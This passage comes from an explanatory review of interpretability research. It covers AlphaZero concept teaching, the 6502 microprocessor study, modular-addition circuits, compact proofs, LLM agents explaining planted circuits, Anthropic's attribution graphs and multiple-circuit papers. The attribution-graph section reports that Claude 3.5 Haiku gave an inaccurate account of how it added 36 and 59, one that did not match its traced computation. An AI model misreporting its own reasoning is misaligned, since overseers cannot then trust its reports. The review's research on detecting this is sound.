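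They suggest that the principle's failure would show up in practice, because no refinement will succeed if a model's parts have no simpler interpretation. A failed search would be useful but ambiguous evidence, since the refinement might not exist or the search might have missed it. The results on circuit discovery give some reason to expect searches to miss things. A success would be easier to interpret, since people could test whether they understood the simpler parts.

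### Learning concepts from machines

The discussion so far has treated the reader's concepts as fixed, but a description that is too long to grasp in today's vocabulary might be short for someone who had learned the right new concepts. For example, vision researchers could replace a long description of a neuron's behaviour with "high-low frequency detector" once they had learned what the term meant.

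Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that interpretability needs many new words. They treat it as a problem of communication between people and machines whose concepts differ. A good new word would be general enough to reuse but specific enough to convey something precise. To test this, they add a word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the vector that represents it. One new word lets users control the length of responses, and another makes responses more varied.

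These experiments show that people can use a new word to convey a fairly precise idea to a model. But length and variety are familiar ideas, so the experiments don't show people learning a concept that only the model had. Explanatory Optimism depends on people learning such concepts, which is harder.

A new word can also create a false impression of understanding. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, argue that making a language model readable requires imposing abstractions on it. Others can then mistake those abstractions for the model's own concepts. The risk is greatest for concepts people find natural, because those seem to need the least checking.

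Pafla and colleagues think understanding comes from what people can do with a system, and they illustrate this with an imaginary clinic. Staff use a points score to decide whether a patient with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day, which requires at least two points. They add one point for an abnormal heart trace, one for a raised level of troponin (a protein that indicates heart damage) and half a point for being over 65, and subtract one if the pain clearly has another cause. A patient over 65 with an abnormal trace has 1.5 points, and a high troponin result raises this to 2.5. Everyone can see that the troponin result changed the decision. The clinic then switches to a chatbot. When a doctor asks whether a normal troponin result would change its recommendation, it replies that this depends on the overall picture.

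The example illustrates a reasonable standard, that an explanation should let people predict the result of changing one thing. It is less persuasive as an objection to looking inside models. Whether an abstraction exists only in the explainer's description is partly an empirical question, which researchers can investigate by intervening on the model.

The most direct attempt to teach people a machine's concepts involved AlphaZero. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that distinguished its preferred lines of play from worse alternatives. They treated these directions as candidate concepts and kept those that were novel, meaning characteristic of AlphaZero's games but not of human games, and teachable, meaning that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn them from example positions.

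Four leading grandmasters tried to solve chess puzzles based on the concepts, studied the moves AlphaZero would have played in the same positions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four matched AlphaZero's moves more often on the new puzzles than on the first set, though some improved more than others.

This is some evidence against the most pessimistic view. The players learned from a network that nobody can fully explain. They learned from examples, much as people learn to recognise a style of painting, with no derivation from the network's weights or definition in words. The researchers had chosen the material because it was unusual in human play, so the result also fits the idea that human concepts can expand.

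The evidence is limited, however. The study had only four players, and all of them went through the same training, so some of the improvement might have come from practice with AlphaZero's general style instead of from learning a particular concept. A player could also have chosen AlphaZero's move for a different reason. Chess is an unusually favourable subject, because the players had studied it for most of their lives and AlphaZero provided a reliable standard for a good move. Most importantly, the researchers deliberately kept the concepts that seemed teachable. The study therefore shows that people can learn some of a machine's unfamiliar concepts, but not what fraction of AlphaZero's concepts they could learn.

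## Tests on systems whose workings are known

Researchers usually have no correct answer against which to check an explanation of a neural network. For example, nobody could check whether the grandmasters who matched AlphaZero's moves had AlphaZero's reasons, because nobody knows what those reasons are. Researchers therefore also try their methods on systems that someone designed, or that are small enough to test on every possible input. If a method fails to recover a good high-level account that people already have of such a system, the problem is the method or how researchers used it.

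### A microprocessor studied like a brain

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the silicon and worked out every connection, so Jonas and Kording could simulate the chip, record all 3,510 transistors and disable any of them. They chose three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours" and recorded it while it started each one.

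Engineers understand this chip at every level. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. The circuit that adds them consists of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods would lead to anything like this description.

In one experiment, researchers disabled a chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling some of the remaining transistors, of which there were at most 385, stopped only one game. A transistor can be necessary for only one game without having a function specific to that game, so it would be wrong to call it a "Donkey Kong transistor". Suppose a transistor carries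 a 1 into the highest digit of the chip's eight-digit binary adder. The chip needs it to add 100 and 50 but not to add 3 and 4. If only Donkey Kong adds large numbers while starting up, only Donkey Kong will fail when that transistor is disabled. The experiment would show that the game needs the transistor but not that the transistor's function is to carry, just as silencing a brain region didn't show what it contributed to the zebra finch's song.

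The other methods also found patterns that were real but not very informative. Some transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, although none of the five that Jonas and Kording examined was directly involved in setting it. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation. A statistical test of which regions influence which others got some connections right and missed an obvious one in Pitfall. The most successful method compressed the activity of all the transistors into six signals. Some of these closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, both important parts of the design. But someone who knew only this would have little idea how the chip carries out an instruction.

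One could object that the tools were crude and that nobody had a hypothesis to test. Jonas and Kording concede much of this. They call their use of the methods naive and note that starting a game uses many of the chip's functions at once. Disabling transistors might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They also think the right structure would be fairly easy to test for once someone had proposed it. A person who understood binary arithmetic could look for an adder. A further problem is that the games are programs stored outside the chip, so even a perfect account of the transistors wouldn't explain Donkey Kong without its code.

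The objection seems largely right. Engineers routinely relate transistors to instructions, so the study can't show that the gap is impossible to cross, but it is good evidence that complete data and generic statistics aren't enough to cross it. Interpretability researchers have since had more success by proposing a specific algorithm and testing whether a network uses it.

### Adding numbers on a circle

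Addition modulo 113 is ordinary addition that wraps around after 112, as hours wrap around after 12. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which wraps to 37. The task has only 12,769 possible pairs of numbers (113 × 113), so researchers can test a network on all of them.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of these pairs. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. The network had learned its own method of adding, which Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights.

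The network first places each number on a circle, by converting *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). Here *w* is 2π*k*/113, and *k* is the number of times that the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle. It then combines the two inputs in the way described by a standard identity:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

A similar identity gives the sine. The network therefore adds two numbers by adding two angles, and the sum wraps around automatically because a full turn leaves the sine and cosine unchanged. It then scores every possible answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is 1 for the right answer and less for any other.

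On a single circle, some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. With *k* = 14, increasing a number by 8 moves it 112/113 of a turn, which is nearly back to where it started. For 100 + 50, the wrong answer 45 therefore scores 0.998. The network avoids this mistake by using five circles and adding up the scores:

| *k* | Score for 37 (right) | Score for 45 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
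| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

The table counts the five circles equally, which the network does only roughly.

Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for this account. The predicted formulas explained between 93% and 98% of the variation in neuron activity along the ten directions that the output layer uses (a sine and a cosine for each circle). Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas based on a single circle increased the network's error measure by only 3% and left its accuracy unchanged. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output seriously harmed performance, but removing everything else reduced the error by 70%. These results would be hard to explain if the network were doing something unrelated.

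The account also explained grokking, the network's sudden improvement on unseen pairs. Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network relied on the circles during training, and found that the method developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while performance on unseen pairs hardly changed. Performance improved suddenly later, when a training rule that favours small weights removed the answers the network had memorised. Here, low-level work explained a large-scale event that had looked like a jump, but it didn't allow them to predict when the jump would happen.

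This is one of the most complete derivations of an algorithm from a trained network's weights. It had the advantage that the concepts it needed, sines and cosines, were already well known in mathematics.

### Clocks, pizzas and shuffles

Later in 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that small changes to the transformer could produce a different method. They called adding angles the clock method and the new one the pizza method.

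An ordinary clock face shows the difference. To add 3 and 5, the clock method turns the hand by three hours and then by five. The pizza method marks 3 and 5 on the rim and finds the midpoint between them, which lies in the direction of 4, half of the answer. Other pairs that add up to 8 have midpoints either in the direction of 4 or directly opposite, towards 10. Each answer therefore has its own line through the centre, like a cut across a pizza. The exceptions are pairs such as 1 and 7, which also add up to 8 but are on opposite sides of the face. Their midpoint is the centre itself, which gives no direction at all. The general rule is

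cos(*wa*) + cos(*wb*) = 2 cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2) cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)

The last factor depends on how far apart the inputs are, and it is zero when they are opposite. A pizza network therefore needs several circles, so that a pair that is opposite on one circle isn't opposite on the others. It should also be less confident about pairs that are nearly opposite on its circles, whereas a pure clock network should not, and experiments can test this difference.

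Researchers also disagreed about how networks perform more general tasks. In mathematics, a group is a set of reversible operations, such as turns of a clock hand or shuffles of a list, where combining any two gives another in the set. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that networks learn one general method for all groups, in which they represent each operation as a matrix and multiply the matrices. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024), Stander, Yu and colleagues studied networks trained on shuffles under the same conditions and reported a different method, which sorts shuffles into classes called cosets. For example, if one shuffle puts Ann second in line and the next moves whoever is second to the front, Ann ends up first, wherever everyone else goes. Enough facts like this determine the whole order. Later that year, Wu, Jaburi and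 colleagues tried to unify the two accounts and to verify the result with a proof of the networks' accuracy.

These disagreements made it seem less likely that an explanation of one network would apply to another. If tiny networks trained on identical data learned unrelated methods, a large model might contain many unrelated methods for a single task.

### Whether a more abstract account settled the dispute

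In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued that all the methods for modular addition are versions of one algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about finding a number from its remainders. Each remainder narrows the possibilities. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

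The number 113 is prime, so it can't be split into smaller factors. McCracken and colleagues argued that the networks use approximate classes instead. In the table above, the circle with *k* = 14 gives high scores to 37 and its neighbours in steps of eight, such as 21, 29, 45 and 53. Each of the other four circles favours a different set of numbers, and only 37 gets the highest score on all five. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of circles needed for one answer to score clearly highest grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. When they trained clocks, pizzas and plain networks on many moduli, the number of circles closely followed a logarithmic curve.

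At this level, "clock" and "pizza" can both be correct descriptions, like the two compatible descriptions of h1 in Network A. But some of the agreement follows from how general the algorithm is. McCracken and colleagues proved that any first-layer neuron whose input follows a simple wave will respond to an approximate class, so showing that the neurons follow waves already implied much of the shared algorithm. The abstract account also leaves out whether a particular network gives uncertain answers for opposite pairs, which was the practical difference between a clock and a pizza.

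Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, studied hundreds of networks that add modulo 59, along with models that Zhong and colleagues had published. They analysed neurons in groups that shared a frequency, rather than one by one. In the first layer of neurons, the supposed clock network had the same flat disc of midpoints as the pizza network, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation. Both kinds of network responded most strongly when the two inputs were close together. The paper concludes that the clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

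The first paper resolves the dispute by treating clock and pizza as different circuits for the same algorithm, while the second finds that the circuits were nearly the same. If the second paper is right, the more abstract description did not reconcile them, though it may have encouraged researchers to look for what the networks had in common. The papers share several authors, so neither independently confirms the other. For most other mathematical groups, the claim that networks learn one kind of structure is still a conjecture.

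In 2023, Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had "fully" reverse-engineered the network's algorithm, and they had strong experimental support. Their account of how the network scores possible answers still largely holds, but the account of how it arrives at those scores has changed. Researchers were still revising the explanation nearly three years later, even though anyone can test the network on every input.

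A poor choice of concepts can hide an algorithm, as it did with modular multiplication. Researchers had analysed multiplication networks with the same waves that worked for addition, found every frequency present at once, and suspected that the networks used a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a workshop paper, traces the many frequencies to the order in which researchers had placed the numbers. If the numbers are ordered as powers of a single number, multiplying them means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 starting from 3⁰ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. With this order, the paper's analysis needed only a few frequencies and showed that the network was doing addition on a circle. The first analysis could easily have led people to conclude that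 they couldn't understand the network, when the problem was how researchers had described it.

### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured the value of explanations of small networks by turning each explanation into a proof that the network reaches a certain accuracy. This is about as close as interpretability has come to the deductive explanations that Hempel and Oppenheim wanted.

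Researchers trained 151 small transformers, starting from different random weights, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average, and all used a simple method. A single attention head puts about 3.4 times as much attention on each number as on the next smaller integer, and copies what it attends to. Given 17, 40, 5 and 39, it puts about 77% of its attention on 40 and nearly all the rest on 39, so the network outputs 40. The weights also show that this account becomes unreliable for numbers up to about 6, where the copying is weak. This matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens about once in 7,000 lists. Olah wanted low-level explanations to predict exceptions in this way.

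The simplest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million lists. A shorter proof uses facts about how the network works to avoid checking most of them, but it must assume the worst about anything it leaves out. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, including these three:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Test every list | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the network's main parts separately | about 34 million | 95.3% |
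| Use more of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs generally required more understanding of the mechanism, and found some evidence that more faithful explanations gave better guarantees. For these networks, researchers can measure the trade-off between length and accuracy that the theorems about explanation length do not settle.

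The third proof guarantees much less because of what the explanation leaves out. The main pattern in the attention weights is about 620 times as strong as the next one, and what remains looks like noise. In practice this noise hardly matters because small errors tend to cancel. If 20 errors of size 1 have random signs, their total is typically between 4 and 5. But a proof has to allow for all 20 having the same sign, and this problem gets worse as errors pass from one part of the network to the next. When Gross and colleagues simplified more of the network without a careful way of limiting these errors, the guaranteed accuracy fell to about 0.0003%.

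A guarantee of 70% therefore doesn't mean that the explanation is only 70% right, because the proof considers the worst case and a user may care much more about what usually happens. But nobody can be sure that the leftover part is harmless until they understand it. Apparent noise can have a structure that people haven't recognised, as it did in the multiplication networks. Later in 2024, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues extended the approach to the ReLU neurons of modular addition networks in *Modular Addition without Black-Boxes*. They interpreted each neuron as calculating the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, so together the neurons approximate an integral.

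### Networks with planted circuits

Researchers can build a network that runs a known algorithm. They write a short program in RASP, a language whose steps correspond to parts of a transformer, and a compiler called Tracr turns it into weights. These weights look very different from those of a trained network, so a collection called InterpBench instead contains networks trained to match such programs under interchange interventions, with a penalty if parts outside the intended circuit affect the output. The resulting networks look more like ordinary ones, but the role of each important part is known.

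Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 of these networks to test whether language model agents can explain how a circuit works. One network calculates the fraction of letters so far that are "x", so the input "c, x, a" gives 0, 1/2 and 1/3. A layer of neurons detects each x, and then an attention head averages the results. The agent is given example inputs and outputs and a list of the components in the circuit. It examines each component, proposes a role for it, and tests the proposal by writing and running code that intervenes on the network.

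The 84 circuits have 163 components in total. The agents had to describe each component, give it one of five general labels, such as "aggregator", and then describe the whole task. Two of the models being tested, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also graded all the descriptions, and the lower of their two grades counted. On a sample, the grades showed substantial agreement with those of human graders.

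| Model | Correct labels | Description quality (0 to 1) | Correct task descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

The labels are the easiest of these measures, since always choosing the most common one would be right 44% of the time. Describing the components is harder, and even the best agents scored below 0.6. Agents using the three stronger models usually proposed roles that fitted their observations but had trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 93% of its attempts, but its experiments were often less suitable.

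The scores for describing the whole task are hard to interpret because an agent can sometimes guess the task from the examples. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without their step-by-step procedure. It described the task correctly as often as the agent that followed the procedure, but it ran an intervention in only 15 cases and never loaded the network in four. Those four answers may describe the behaviour correctly, but they provide no evidence about the mechanism. The component descriptions are a better test of whether an agent can infer an algorithm from a circuit.

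### How far small systems support claims about large ones

The modular addition and largest-number networks show that people can sometimes get from a trained network's weights to an algorithm they understand. They are much weaker evidence of how often this will be possible, since researchers chose these tasks because they are simple and people already understand the mathematics. Nanda and colleagues point out that their analysis took a lot of manual work on a network with a single circuit, while larger models have more and bigger circuits and do much harder tasks. Superposition makes the comparison harder still, since a large model's features share neurons.

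Planted circuits are also favourable cases because a clean high-level account of them has to exist. Training forces the network to match a short program, and the circuits average about two components each. A language model trained on ordinary text might have no such account for most of its behaviour. A method that works on planted circuits has therefore passed a necessary test but could still fail on the models people use.

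Failures are somewhat more informative than successes, because if a method gives wrong answers about a simple, known system, people need a good reason to trust it on a complicated, unknown one. But a failure isn't conclusive, because a method might work on neural networks but not on microprocessors, and a tiny model might lack the structure that a method designed for large models is meant to find.

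Khan and colleagues ran a small, direct test of whether results from planted circuits carry over to an ordinary language model. They gave three of the agents a ten-component circuit that other researchers had found in Llama-3-8B, where it adds three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight components correctly and two partly, and GPT-5.4 described six correctly and three partly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had described the planted circuits best, got only one right and seven wrong. Ten components from one circuit are too few to rank the models. Gemini's main mistake was that it often took a signal that accompanied the answer for one that helped produce it. This mistake is familiar from the microprocessor, where some transistors seemed to respond to the brightness of a pixel that they had no direct part in setting.

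## Circuit studies in language models

Researchers don't know in advance which circuits an ordinary language model contains, so they judge a proposed circuit by whether it predicts what happens when they intervene on the model. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) did this for the name task, in which a model should continue "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". It traced the behaviour in OpenAI's GPT-2 small (2019) to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that one name occurs twice. Others use this information to direct attention away from the repeated name, and the final heads copy the remaining name to the output.

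Wang and colleagues linked a list of model parts to an algorithm that people can follow, but the explanation was incomplete. When they disabled the heads that copy the correct name, backup heads that had done little before took over. A few other heads made the right answer less likely by lowering the probability of whichever names they attended to. An attention head also does unrelated jobs in other texts, so a label like "copies names" describes only part of its function. Later studies therefore broke models into smaller units.

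### Building an attribution graph

In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on a method that uses features instead of whole heads. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features led to one piece of output and how strongly they influenced one another. One example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly continues with "Austin".

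The researchers begin by training a replacement model. In a transformer, layers of attention heads alternate with layers of neurons, which process the information at each position in the text separately. The replacement keeps the attention layers but uses features instead of neurons, with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers train the features to reproduce the output of each layer of neurons, with a penalty for being active too often. After training, about 235 features were active at a typical position. The features are initially unlabelled because nobody specifies which concepts they should represent.

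The features capture only part of what the neurons do. For each prompt, the researchers add the rest back as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, and fix the attention patterns to those of the original model. These corrections guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

With attention fixed, each feature's input is a sum, to which another feature contributes its activation multiplied by the weight between them. In an invented example, a "Texas" feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature contributes 2 units. A "say a capital" feature with an activation of 3 and a weight of 1 contributes 3, so "say Austin" receives 5 units in total. A program traces these contributions backwards from the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so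 the program then prunes the graph by dropping whatever had little influence on the output. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes while reducing the amount of behaviour explained by about 20%.

Up to this point, people have chosen the prompt and the settings, and computers have done the rest. The high-level concepts come from people in the next three steps:

- **Naming:** researchers read examples of text that activate each feature and write a label for it. They sometimes started from automatic labels but found human ones more reliable.
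- **Grouping:** they combine features by hand into larger nodes. One of the features in the "Texas" group responds to text about law and government in Texas, but they judged that the legal part didn't matter for this prompt. They tried several automatic ways of grouping, and none was good enough.
- **Selecting:** they decide which groups belong in the story. They usually leave out parts they consider necessary but boring, such as features that register that a prompt is about mathematics.

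"Texas" is therefore a linking premise of the kind Nagel's bridge laws supply, and researchers need evidence that it is the right one.

### From Dallas to Austin

In the finished diagram, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "say a capital" together activate "say Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin", which looks like a memorised shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model uses both routes.

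They tested this on the original model. When they pushed the "Dallas" features below zero, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named the capital of a different state. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features instead, the model no longer answered with a capital. They then ran a similar prompt about Oakland to find the features for California. Suppressing "Texas" in the Dallas prompt and activating "California" in its place made the model answer "Sacramento".

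The swap is good evidence of an intermediate step, because a model that had only memorised the link between Dallas and Austin would not be expected to name the capital of California. Lindsey and colleagues had also fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not regroup the features to suit the result. Other aspects of the method made the tests easier to pass, though. Researchers chose how strongly to change the features, and in the methods paper they typically tried several ranges of layers and kept the one with the largest effect. The intervention also guaranteed that some of the effects on other features would agree with the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output.

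The same method supports the claim that a model can plan a rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". In a random sample of 25 other poems, they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, the same kind of intervention at any other position had no effect.

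Both Kim and his critics would have wanted this kind of evidence. It is less certain how widely the claim applies, because Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. They can't tell whether the model had no plan in the other poems or whether their features missed it.

### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two main routes at once. One estimates the size of the answer, with a feature that responds to sums near 92. The other uses only the last digits, with a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, which leads to features for answers ending in 5. The only number within five of 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two routes together give the right answer without carrying a 1.

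Ameisen and colleagues can also explain why the model needs a feature for the pair of digits, instead of going straight to their sum. Before the threshold that decides whether a feature is active, its input from two numbers *a* and *b* has the form u(*a*) + v(*b*). For any such feature,

[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one of the brackets on the right must be positive too. This means the feature also responds to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" in a single step. The network needs an intermediate step, which the features for pairs of digits provide.

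The interventions mostly agreed with the graph. Suppressing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last digit but left the estimate of size mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The 8 would make sense if the model were now adding 9 to 9. But suppressing the final 9 gave 91, when adding 6 to 6 would suggest 92, so Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

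Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, and it matches the traced computation for the last digit but not for the carrying. The longer conversation activated the same kinds of features as the short prompt, so the model doesn't seem to have switched methods. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to add and to explain addition by separate processes, and that it learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text.

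The model's account of its own computation is a high-level explanation that gives the right output through the wrong steps. Researchers could detect this because they had a circuit to compare it with, which is the kind of check Olah hoped circuits would provide. A single example is weak evidence of how often models' accounts of themselves are wrong.

Addition is also an unusually easy case for naming features, because researchers can test each feature on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. When Ameisen and colleagues first labelled the features from samples of text, they made many mistakes, such as labelling a feature for "6 plus 9" as "the answer ends in 5". They expect labels to be worse for vaguer subjects, such as subtly different kinds of refusal, where nobody can list every case.

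### How much of the model the graphs capture

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes explain only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues report several other measures, some of them for a smaller research model with 18 layers:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Replacement's most likely next word matches the original's (18-layer model) | 50% of prompts |
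| Reconstruction error (18-layer model) | about 11.5% |
| Reconstruction error (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 21.7% |
| Correlation between a feature's predicted and measured influence on another | 0.72 |
| Similarity of the predicted and actual direction of change, one layer after an intervention (1 is perfect) | about 0.8 |

The 50% figure comes from a fairly hard test, which used the replacement model without error nodes on prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident. The last figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the differences between the two models grow considerably over later layers. A replacement model can also get better at imitating the original without working more like it. Making the replacement larger improved its reconstruction of the neurons' output but, if anything, made its responses to interventions slightly less faithful.

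The graphs also vary in how much they attribute to error nodes. For one prompt in the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues calculated that 61% of the influence on the output could be traced through features back to the words of the prompt. The rest began at error nodes. Pruning removes more. On another prompt, light pruning kept 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87, while heavy pruning kept 27 nodes and a score of 0.58. A graph small enough to read quickly may therefore omit a lot of what produced the answer.

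When the method works, a trained person can often see the main mechanism within ten minutes and the overall picture within an hour or two, though testing takes longer. Anthropic has since open-sourced the software, and Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations have published replications and extensions.

### Whether a task has only one circuit

After Wang and colleagues' work, researchers often wrote about "the" circuit for the name task. Two 2026 papers that share an author tested whether a task has only one circuit.

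Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 small for circuits that could do a task alone, with every other connection set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. For the name task, the first circuit had 1,158 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections and the second had 1,289. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one every time, but they shared only 96 connections, 4.1% of the connections used by either. On eight other tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%, and every circuit was more than 91% accurate.

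Chen and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, large networks contain many circuits that do the same task and barely overlap. They explain this by the fact that a model's output depends on a sum of many contributions. Suppose 100 connections each add one unit of support for the right name, and 20 units are enough. Any 20 of the connections will then work, so the 100 can be divided into five separate circuits.

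But counting connections may exaggerate the difference between these circuits. They share 96 connections, about twice the 46 expected from two random sets of the same sizes. Deleting the first circuit from the model removes only 96 of the second circuit's connections, yet accuracy falls to 46%, slightly worse than guessing. Either the shared connections matter far more than their number suggests, or the remaining connections interfere with the task. In a series of 20 searches, 11 connections appeared in every circuit, and a circuit with only 11 shared connections was over 90% accurate.

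Three connections were enough for 86.7% accuracy. They form a chain from the input, through the first layer of neurons and one attention head, to the output. Wang and colleagues had identified this head as one that lowers the probability of names it attends to. With its other inputs set to zero, the head can't attend selectively, so it probably attends about equally to every word. Kristi's name occurs twice in the mango example and Juana's once, so the head would suppress "Kristi" twice as strongly. If this is right, the chain succeeds by a much simpler method than the full model's, and its accuracy is little evidence of how the full model does the task.

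Chen and colleagues argue that even these three connections are not essential. Removing any one from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two cuts it to about 31%. Removing all three from the circuits found earlier reduced their average accuracy to 52.3%, and a search that could not use any of the three found no circuit more than 80% accurate. Chen and colleagues found good circuits without them only after splitting the prompts according to the order of the names. Within each half, the right answer is always in the same place, so a circuit could output the first name, or the second, without detecting which one is repeated. These circuits are therefore weak evidence that the model has another way of doing the original task.

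The number of circuits researchers find also depends on the criterion a circuit must meet. Using a different search method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits that only had to favor the right name with circuits that had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6% under the first criterion and 34% under the second.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits that look different compute different things. The models' task was to copy a word. After "A B C D", some unrelated words and then "A B C", the model should continue with "D". The researchers drew the words at random from four frequency bands, ranging from rare to very common. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, with three repetitions for each of the four bands and a mixed control.

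In the largest model, two circuits for the same band shared 38.5% of their connections on average, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands, a small but statistically reliable difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues then added the connections that appeared in only one band's circuits to a core shared by all conditions. In that model, the added connections improved performance on the other bands 97% as much as on their own. Without the core, they achieved nothing. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

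To check that their tests could detect real differences, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. In six of these models, direct tests had shown that the rules used different components, and the circuit tests detected the difference in all six. The main result is still limited because the tests could miss very small effects and didn't examine separate positions in the text or the features inside a component.

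The two papers agree that a discovered circuit is one of many that could have been found. Their titles and conclusions conflict mainly because they use "mechanism" differently. Chen and colleagues count circuits with different connections as different mechanisms, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues count them as one if they work equally well on each other's inputs and their internal states are interchangeable. Since Chen and colleagues didn't test what their circuits compute at each step, their results do not show that GPT-2 has several algorithms for the name task. The papers disagree more substantially about whether circuits share a common core. Their results on this question are hard to compare because their methods differ so much, with Chen and colleagues deliberately making their circuits differ and requiring only that they produce the right name.

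### Heuristics and algorithms

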